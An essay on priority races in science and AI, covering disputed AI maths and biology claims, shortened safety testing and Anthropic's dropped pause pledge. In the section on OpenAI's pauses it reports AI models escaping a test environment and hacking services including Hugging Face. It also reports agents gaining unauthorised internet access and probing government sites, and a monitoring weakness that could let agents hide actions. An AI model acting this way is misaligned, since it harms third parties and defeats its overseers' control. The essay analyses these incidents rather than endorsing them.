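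Structural biologists who publish within a month of the winner lose no citations, so by their standard a two-day lead would not matter. OpenAI and DeepMind both acted as though it did. DeepMind announced its result before the agreed date, even though that result had a certificate and OpenAI's did not. The Sizzle reported that the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said his organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI claims. News coverage probably explains the hurry better than scientific credit does, because journalists write about the first gold medal only once, while citations build up over years.

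### Ten problems that mathematicians had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" there. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then made a stronger claim, that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

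Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-5 to find published papers that he missed. The researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

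One message to Bloom would have prevented the error. The rewards of a bold claim on social media may explain why nobody sent it. Fear of being scooped is an unlikely reason, because there is no sign that anyone else was about to claim the same ten results. A wrong post can get a day of attention before it is corrected, and deleting it has few consequences, whereas a wrong result earned nothing in the invented race between two laboratories. Researchers also have a reason to describe finding a forgotten paper as a proof, because finding one is useful but earns less credit.

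OpenAI's later claims held up better. In January 2026 OpenAI and Harmonic said their systems had solved an Erdős problem, although some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work (TechSpot). In May OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the disproof as AI-generated.

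### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether speeds in an initially smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time under these equations. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven problems, and they set a new, unreleased model to work on the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 copies working together reached a proof in roughly 88 hours. The proof covers a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, a version the prize rules accept. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

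The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The two were collaborating in a personal capacity. They had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but not Navier–Stokes itself. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. Like Joliot's team in 1939, it had overestimated its rivals. The episode also resembles the invention of the transistor, where knowing that something was possible could be enough for others to do it.

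Buckmaster published the pair's results under protest, within hours of OpenAI's announcement. He apologised for the state of the papers and said that outside pressure had forced him to publish before they were ready (Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*). By his own account, then, the race made him publish worse work. The explanations suffered more than the proofs, since the pair had published the papers in a form that others could check.

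The two sides dispute what they said in private. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and that Bubeck threatened Buckmaster's career. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from his own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author. He apologised for the remark about a career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both accounts and notes that neither has been independently tested.

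Bubeck's first message to Alpöge is better evidence of motive, because he wrote it before the quarrel. It offered the pair all the "academic accolades" for the result. OpenAI then thought the pair had solved the problem too, so it was partly offering them credit it believed they had earned. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company also offered to suggest that they receive the prize and to make Buckmaster lead author of the rewritten proof. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. A company that wanted the credit mathematicians get for a theorem would be unlikely to offer so much of it to others. OpenAI more likely wanted credit for having a model that could prove the theorem. Altman said of the effort that "we were curious if ours could do it too".

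The priority rule gives OpenAI the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, but mathematicians have spread it more widely. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that the proof follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng suggested. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority on the version of the Euler problem they solved.

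### Four years against 21 hours

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system pairs a repeating pattern of DNA with a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of such enzymes, and about 950 copies of Claude then searched a database for 21 hours, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The company suggested that the system might work as a gene-editing tool, as CRISPR does, but nobody yet knows what it does.

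Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had published nothing about it, but for three of those years they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre fears that Anthropic used this material to train later versions. Anthropic replied in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the unpublished work. Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme,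 and claims only to have discovered the repeating pattern beside it.

If both accounts are true, Anthropic and the Copenhagen group made the same discovery independently, much as Darwin and Wallace did. Anthropic was first under the priority rule, but the Copenhagen group could still win much of the credit with better evidence, as Darwin did, because the system's function is still an open question.

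Anthropic announced the finding before any journal had reviewed it. According to *Лаборатория Anthropic совершила научный прорыв*, a summary of The Verge's reporting by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, the company said early results are worth sharing to show what Claude can do and to tell scientists what it is working on. The article adds that Anthropic wants to recruit scientists and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Researchers at a company with these aims have good reason to announce a promising pattern right away, whereas a university biologist might first spend a year finding out what it is for.

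### How mathematicians judge 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Some of the papers claim progress on other Millennium Prize Problems.

A group of mathematicians had already set out how companies should release AI-generated mathematics. OpenAI had approached some of them about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose members are unpaid. The table compares the requests in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) with what OpenAI did, as described in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*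 and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used a GitHub repository, where earlier versions stay public |
| The model's name and the prompts | Published neither |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for 10 of the 372 groups |
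| The time and cost of each result | Gave an average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Proofs that a computer can check, as far as possible | Supplied them for many results |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems posed |

The last row matters because a list of successes is little use for judging a model without the failures. Merton's lists of multiples were hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers gave both figures when they said that their system had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems.

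The number of problems OpenAI posed does not give a success rate, because one problem can lead to several papers and OpenAI chose which to publish. Correctness is easier to assess, at least in part, because many of the proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the paper's title claims, and whether it matters. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). These 17 papers are about 2% of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher, since experts may need months to read the rest. One mathematician told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have put the paper on his favourite problem "straight into the bin" because he couldn't understand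 it (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)).

Priority is harder to settle than correctness. AGMAI wants companies to search the literature and cite whoever first had each idea, even if the model reached it independently. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard later in October went further, recommending in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) that the field stop placing primary value on being first to demonstrate a result, especially where anyone could get the argument from AI tools with little work. They also want credit for people whose own proofs overlap with AI-generated ones. In effect, they proposed to reduce the reward for being first because first proofs had become so easy to produce.

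### Credit without disclosure

Dasgupta and David's defence of the priority rule assumes that scientists have to disclose whatever they want credit for. OpenAI disclosed its theorems, but people admired the company mainly for its model, which it kept private.

Suppose a discovery is worth 10 in credit, and keeping the method secret is worth 6 as a lead over rivals. A scientist who can't get the credit without explaining her method will publish it, because 10 is more than 6. A company that can post a proof for anyone to check, while keeping the system that produced it secret, gets both, for a total of 16. Doubling the credit gives the scientist a stronger reason to disclose her method but doesn't give the company one. Keeping the system secret is particularly easy with proofs in Lean, because readers can trust them without knowing where they came from, whereas other laboratories still have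 to test a biological finding.

In September OpenAI said that its model had "resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems" without naming them. By contrast, Wiener's rival Bouligand had put his results in a dated, sealed envelope. Mathematicians who had spent years on an open problem could not tell whether it was on OpenAI's list. When AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should handle such results, more than 600 replied. AGMAI's members asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI declined, saying it needed such tests to improve its tools, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The newspaper adds that in the days before the October release, mathematicians hurried to publish their own AI-assisted work so that OpenAI would not scoop them.

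In an open letter in September, 25 mathematicians had already complained that companies often announce solutions "in a rush", with no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work (Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). In June, others had used the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics to object to results published in press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them (The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*).

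The companies also sell the tools that their academic rivals use. Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout their project. OpenAI says nobody there looked at the work before the pair released it. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but "cannot rule out" the possibility. A researcher who fears theft, as Boyle did, can publish early and accept a rougher paper, as Buckmaster did, or keep unfinished ideas away from the tools. Avoiding the tools slows her down and also hides her work from everyone else.

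### What researchers say moves them

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2015 that he expected governments to misuse the technology. The New Yorker reported that when the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he carried on with the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". This is strong evidence that a scientist can see a danger and continue anyway, since Hinton had nothing to gain by admitting it. It is weaker evidence about credit, because credit requires being first, and someone who loves finding things out can enjoy a discovery that another person has already made.

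The economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) examined the pay scientists give up for scientific freedom, rather than their stated motives. Stern surveyed postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers. He compared offers made to the same person because more able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which can hide a trade-off between the two. Employers that let their researchers publish and pursue their own questions offered lower pay. Scientists may accept lower pay partly as an investment, since publications help them get their next job.

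Researchers who join a leading AI company often make the opposite trade, accepting limits on what they can publish in return for high pay and far more computing power than a university can offer. They may care less about credit than Stern's biologists did, or expect to get it in other ways. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper lists the company as its author, but Bubeck and Brown argued about it in public under their own names.

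For the companies, credit and money are hard to separate. The $1 million prize can't have been OpenAI's reason for attempting Navier–Stokes, since the attempt cost more than that and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it. Being known for the best model is worth much more. Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician who helped write the Leiden Declaration, said the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and using mathematics to attract investment (Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026)). Harris is a critic and was describing other people's motives, but OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares in 2026, and investors would notice mathematical results.

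The participants in these disputes have hardly mentioned national rivalry when discussing them. It may matter more when companies decide how fast to train and release their models, but it doesn't explain the rush to announce an olympiad score.

The belief that one's own side should lead is better documented. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk, with whom he founded OpenAI later that year, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. This belief gives people as much reason to hurry as wanting credit does, so an outsider can't tell the two motives apart by how fast someone works. But if an equally careful rival pulled ahead, only the person who wants credit should mind. Altman's wording allowed for someone else to be first, but in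 the same email he proposed starting his own project.

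## Have AI developers given up caution in order to be first?

A developer has given up caution in order to be first if it took less care than it otherwise would have, and did so to get ahead of a rival. The evidence about AI companies is much better on the first point than on the second. Outsiders can't easily check a company's motives, but they can see when it made a decision and often what it gave up. Most of the evidence concerns harm risk, for example whether a company checks that a new model won't help criminals or act against its instructions.

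### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI announced its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic dangers into one week. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but that the schedule was tight. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testing had taken nine days and that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference. OpenAI said that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

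In this case a rival's event seems to have set the deadline, which makes it the clearest reported example of a developer rushing to be first. However, both newspapers relied largely on unnamed people, some of whom may have had grievances against the company.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week to test it, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023. One of GPT-4's testers said they had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

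Testing periods did not shrink steadily between GPT-4 and o3. According to OpenAI, outside testers could use early versions of o1 from early August to mid-September 2024, about six weeks, and the full version from October, about two months before its release. The figures also measure different things, since GPT-4's six months included much work on making the model safer, while GPT-4o's nine days covered one set of internal tests. A short test may also be as good as a long one if more of it is automated or the testers already know a similar model. The number of serious problems testers missed would be a better measure of care, but the companies publish too little for outsiders to work that out.

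### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic adopted a voluntary set of safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of the policy without that pledge. A board member described the old approach as tying the company to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

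Anthropic made the same argument at greater length in the policy, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a rival. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July and kept the appendix. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

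Companies seldom name their rivals as the reason for relaxing a safety rule, so this is strong evidence that competition influenced the decision. Anthropic's reasoning, like the argument for matching a hasty rival in the two-lab example, is sound if its rivals are hasty. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody pauses, even if each would have been willing to pause with the rest.

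Withdrawing a promise is also different from taking a risk. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June. He thought this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches). Amodei is the only source for the size of the loss, but anyone could see that Mythos wasn't on general sale. So Anthropic was giving up sales for the sake of caution in February, the same month it dropped its promise to pause. Since then it has been freer to decide when caution is worth the loss, and its position in the race is one of the things it considers.

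### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic later found that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe OpenAI's response.

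OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the July incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to hack at a level that OpenAI's safety rules class as critical. Axios reports that the company denied that it was simply reacting to the breach.

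OpenAI admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure for only part of this. Monitoring the models takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it takes to run them, so a developer that monitored everything would use a sixth of its combined computing power for running and monitoring on the monitoring alone. OpenAI will need that extra computing power in every month of the race, while a two-week pause happens once.

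Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune. OpenAI later reported that it had restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold.

In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, after a research model gained limited internet access without permission. It was the second halt in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI announced the pause a few hours after disclosing that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in its extra safeguards and that it expected to need more pauses.

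The second pause ended on 1 October. It lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have begun around 20 September, about five days before the announcement. Publicity about the government websites therefore probably didn't cause it. The company may still have expected trouble, since politicians were already pressing it over the July incident.

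Outside evidence about the repairs is limited. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

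### Delays at other times and companies

Three other delays in the autumn of 2026 are harder to assess. On 31 August, a month after disclosing its own incidents, Anthropic said that it had halted outside hacking tests of its models and paused its higher-risk training for several weeks. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, and implied that AI companies didn't need to slow down together. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

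OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was the most obvious sacrifice of the three, because the company had planned to release the new model to the public within weeks. The evidence for all three cases comes from the companies themselves or from a newspaper's account of internal tests.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to make the model's behaviour more reliable and to protect the model from theft.

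Anthropic stopped only some of its work. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Moving engineers is a bigger sacrifice for a company than changing a date, because it can't easily recover the lost months of their work.

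Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model (one of its most capable) to help build the next. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors who want new models quickly. Another likely reason is that Amodei wanted a law requiring every leading company to wait, whereas Anthropic was waiting alone.

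Tech Trenches doubts that the six-week delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic knew the original starting date or will see the new one, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, although it held back some newer models from general release. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could get it into legal trouble.

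### When competition rewards care

Competition can also make developers more careful, if customers, employees or governments prefer a safe company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" and said Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

Amodei's follow-up essay in November explained how this works in recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about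 it. That mistake could still lead those companies to adopt good practices.

A recent case shows both the strength and the limits of this effect. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. Two months later thezvi thought both companies were doing useful things but giving the evaluators less access than promised. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings, though Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Companies can quickly match a rival's promise of access, but keeping it is harder because they have to show trade secrets to outsiders.

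Regulators may also reward caution. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that already follows such rules has less to change when they become compulsory.

Investors' views are harder to judge. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning when newspapers reported the six-week delay. But the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy the shares, so the rise is poor evidence that investors liked the delay.

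Slowing down may even save a company money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the call to slow down came from the company then in the lead, which was preparing to sell its shares. Neither point shows that Amodei was insincere, but a leader benefits if everyone else slows down too.

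All of these rewards go to care that other people can see. Customers notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can't tell how well a company watches its unreleased models. Before July, OpenAI monitored the training runs and internal uses that it considered most dangerous but left out some others in which models could use tools. Monitoring these too would have earned it little praise, because few people knew about the gap.

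### What each explanation predicts

Prestige, revenue, rivalry between states and plain error could each explain why a developer took too little care, but they predict somewhat different behaviour.

| Explanation | When care should slip | What the developer should protect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prestige | When a rival is about to claim the same achievement | The announcement, even if sales come much later |
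| Revenue | When safety work delays something customers would buy | Products on sale, and any safety that customers notice |
| State rivalry | When foreign developers are close behind | The lead over other countries, more than the lead over companies at home |
| Plain error | At any time, whether or not a rival is close | Nothing in particular |

The launch of GPT-4o fits the first two explanations best. If the Wall Street Journal was right, executives deliberately chose the date because of Google, not foreign competition. Launching a day before Google's conference brings attention, which brings both esteem and customers, so the launch doesn't show which of the two OpenAI wanted.

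Prestige and revenue are easier to tell apart as motives in Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Anthropic gave up sales, but by announcing the model it still received credit for building it, much as the H5N1 researchers could have published their conclusions without their methods. This sort of caution would be easy for a company that cared mostly about prestige, but harder for one that cared only about revenue, unless it expected an accident to cost more than the lost sales. GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case, except that OpenAI seems to have gained little credit for a model that failed the company's own tests.

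The pauses mostly did not affect products already on sale. OpenAI continued its customer work in August, and Anthropic delayed a model that it had not begun to train. Concern for revenue would explain this, but so would concern about danger, because the July incidents happened during tests of models that weren't yet on sale. The pauses therefore don't show which concern mattered more.

Rivalry with China explains less of the hurry than company leaders sometimes suggest. Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead, compared with 12% to 23% of its lead over China. If China were the only rival that mattered, Anthropic could have delayed twice as long without losing a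 larger share of its lead.

Rivalry with China may be why Amodei does not want to go much further. According to thezvi, he considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop the technology first. State rivalry may therefore limit the length of any delay, while competition at home determines how much companies hurry from month to month.

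Error is the most natural explanation of the July incidents. OpenAI had monitored the runs it thought were most dangerous and misjudged the risk of the others, a mistake people also make when they aren't in a hurry. Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company, had incidents too. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mistakes this common suggest a blind spot across the industry more than recklessness at one company.

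Racing and error may both be correct explanations, however, because haste makes mistakes more likely. Hill and Stein could separate the two in structural biology because some publicly funded groups had little reason to race. AI has no similar comparison group, because every developer that can train the most capable models has rivals. The best substitute would be a record of a manager rejecting a proposed safety measure because it would take too long. The reports about GPT-4o come close. In its August account, OpenAI described what its monitoring had left out but didn't say whether anyone had asked for more monitoring.

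These four explanations also leave out the belief that the world will be safer if one's own company leads. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who thinks Amodei wants Anthropic to build superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors, including OpenAI and the Chinese government. That belief would explain nearly everything Anthropic did in 2026, including dropping the pledge, withholding Mythos and delaying its next model by weeks rather than years, so it is hard to test against any of these decisions.

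### How much a pause can show

A pause is evidence of real concern for safety only if a developer without that concern would have been less likely to pause. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to care about safety for its own sake or only about its reputation. After a public incident, the first kind of company might pause 90% of the time and the second kind 80%. Seeing a pause would then raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the company is the first kind from 50% to only 53%.

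Now suppose there has been no incident, and the first kind of company would delay a model 40% of the time and the second kind 10%. A delay then raises the chance that a company is the first kind to 80%. By this reasoning, Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses in August and September, which both followed incidents.

Tech Trenches' objection weakens the evidence but doesn't remove it. If outsiders can't check a delay, a company that cares only about its reputation can easily announce one. If it would do so 30% of the time, an announcement raises the chance that a company is of the first kind to only 57%. These percentages are invented to illustrate why it matters whether evaluators can confirm the dates and see how many engineers changed jobs.

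Anthropic's position in the race matters too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a long lead can be cautious and still win, and Karpf thought that Anthropic was winning in September. The company, which said in February that stopping alone made little sense, could therefore have been racing throughout 2026 and still have accepted a six-week delay in November. If it fell behind, a similar delay would hurt its chances more, and its policy would no longer require it to pause.

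## What would make care pay in a research race?

A scientist who spends an extra month checking a result may lose the race, and an AI company that pauses alone may lose its lead. Care would put them at less of a disadvantage if second place were better rewarded, if haste brought a penalty, or if rivals agreed not to race. Journals, courts and AI companies have begun to try all three.

### Paying the runner-up

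In January 2018 PLOS Biology announced that it would consider papers that confirm or extend a study somebody else had just published. Its staff editors (2018), in *The importance of being second*, compared such work to being the second to climb Everest, which is still an incredible achievement. By 2022 all PLOS journals offered this scoop protection, according to PLOS's *research revealed* (2022). Under PLOS's *Complementary Research* policy, editors don't count a similar paper or preprint against authors if it came out after they submitted their own or in the six months before. eLife has a similar policy, and argued in *Beyond scoops to best practices* that two groups rarely do exactly the same experiments, so a second paper adds context as well as credibility.

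A journal can adopt this policy without anyone else's agreement. The six-month limit makes copying harder. Structural biologists typically took 1.8 years to get from x-ray data to a finished structure, so a team that started only after seeing a rival's paper would struggle to submit in time. The limit gives much less protection in a field where copying takes days, and OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its Navier–Stokes proof.

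Evidence that scoop protection makes scientists more careful is hard to find, but Hill and Stein's figures suggest how much of the citation loss from being scooped it might remove. For papers in ranked journals, about three-quarters of that loss came from the journal where the second paper appeared. If editors' reluctance to publish scooped papers explains all of that share, protection at every journal would remove it. Protection at a few journals would remove less, particularly if *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* still rejected most papers that reached them after a rival's.

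Scientists have less reason to hurry when they lose less credit by finishing second. In the earlier example of two scientists who are certain they are racing, raising the runner-up's share from 79% to 90% of the winner's credit lengthens their maturation time from 1.7 to 2.0 years and raises quality from .82 to .87. However, everyone waits about three and a half months longer for the result.

Correcting scientists' fears of being scooped could do more, and no journal would have to change its rules. In the same example, scientists who shared the surveyed structural biologists' fears would work more than half a year longer if they learned how small the measured loss from being scooped is.

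Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, divide priority into disclosure, when a scientist releases a discovery to the world, and validation, when others judge whether it is accurate and important. Biologists usually do both through a single journal paper. If the date of a preprint decided priority, a scientist could take her time over the full paper. But she might rush the preprint instead, as Buckmaster did with his papers on the Euler equations.

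### Making haste expensive

In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the scientist collects data, and promises to publish whatever the result. Tiokhin and colleagues' simulations suggest that the extra preparation discourages small, quick studies. The journal's promise should also make scientists less afraid of being scooped.

Registered reports also make it easier to see when a scientist cuts corners. If she promised to test 60 people and tested 20, reviewers would notice. She could still cheat by running the study before registering it, although the dates on her raw data might reveal this. Registered reports also delay the start of a study and require scientists to show unpublished ideas to reviewers, who may be rivals. They suit some work better than others. A psychologist can register a test of a hypothesis, but a biologist who wants to know the shape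 of a protein may have no hypothesis to test.

Structural biologists must deposit their data, which are checked automatically. A single journal that demanded data might lose authors to others, so such a rule works best if the leading journals adopt it together. The Protein Data Bank's quality scores make poor work visible, but teams still rushed their most promising structures. Visibility is evidently not enough of a deterrent if editors publish the papers anyway.

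Lean imposes a firmer penalty for gaps, because a proof that has one fails the check, but it also makes it easier for a company to keep its methods secret.

These remedies do little about harm risk, since an accurate paper can describe a dangerous experiment. Courts and regulators can make harm expensive for whoever causes it. In the winner-take-all version of the two-lab example, haste was the better choice whatever the rival did. Suppose that a hasty winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and must pay a fine if it does. Care then becomes the better choice against a careful rival if the fine is above 6.7, and against a hasty rival if it is above 20. A fine of 20 is twice the prize, and a lab might not have the money.

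In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general accused the company of a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A large penalty might change how other companies weigh a delay. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, wants companies to be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI laws. He doesn't think liability is enough on its own. It works mainly after the damage is done, and nobody could collect a fine after the worst disasters.

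### Finishing together

Some rival laboratories avoid the race by submitting their papers at the same time and announcing the finding jointly, a trend that *Beyond scoops to best practices* describes at eLife.

Joint publication requires agreement only from the rivals. In the invented race in which two laboratories could check a result or skip the check, it would give each laboratory 50 for a checked result, compared with 45 if both skipped. It is less attractive to a team that knows it is ahead. That team would give up half the reward if the winner took everything, but only 6 points out of 100 under the measured 56 to 44 split of citations. Smaller premiums for finishing first therefore make cooperation easier as well as reducing haste.

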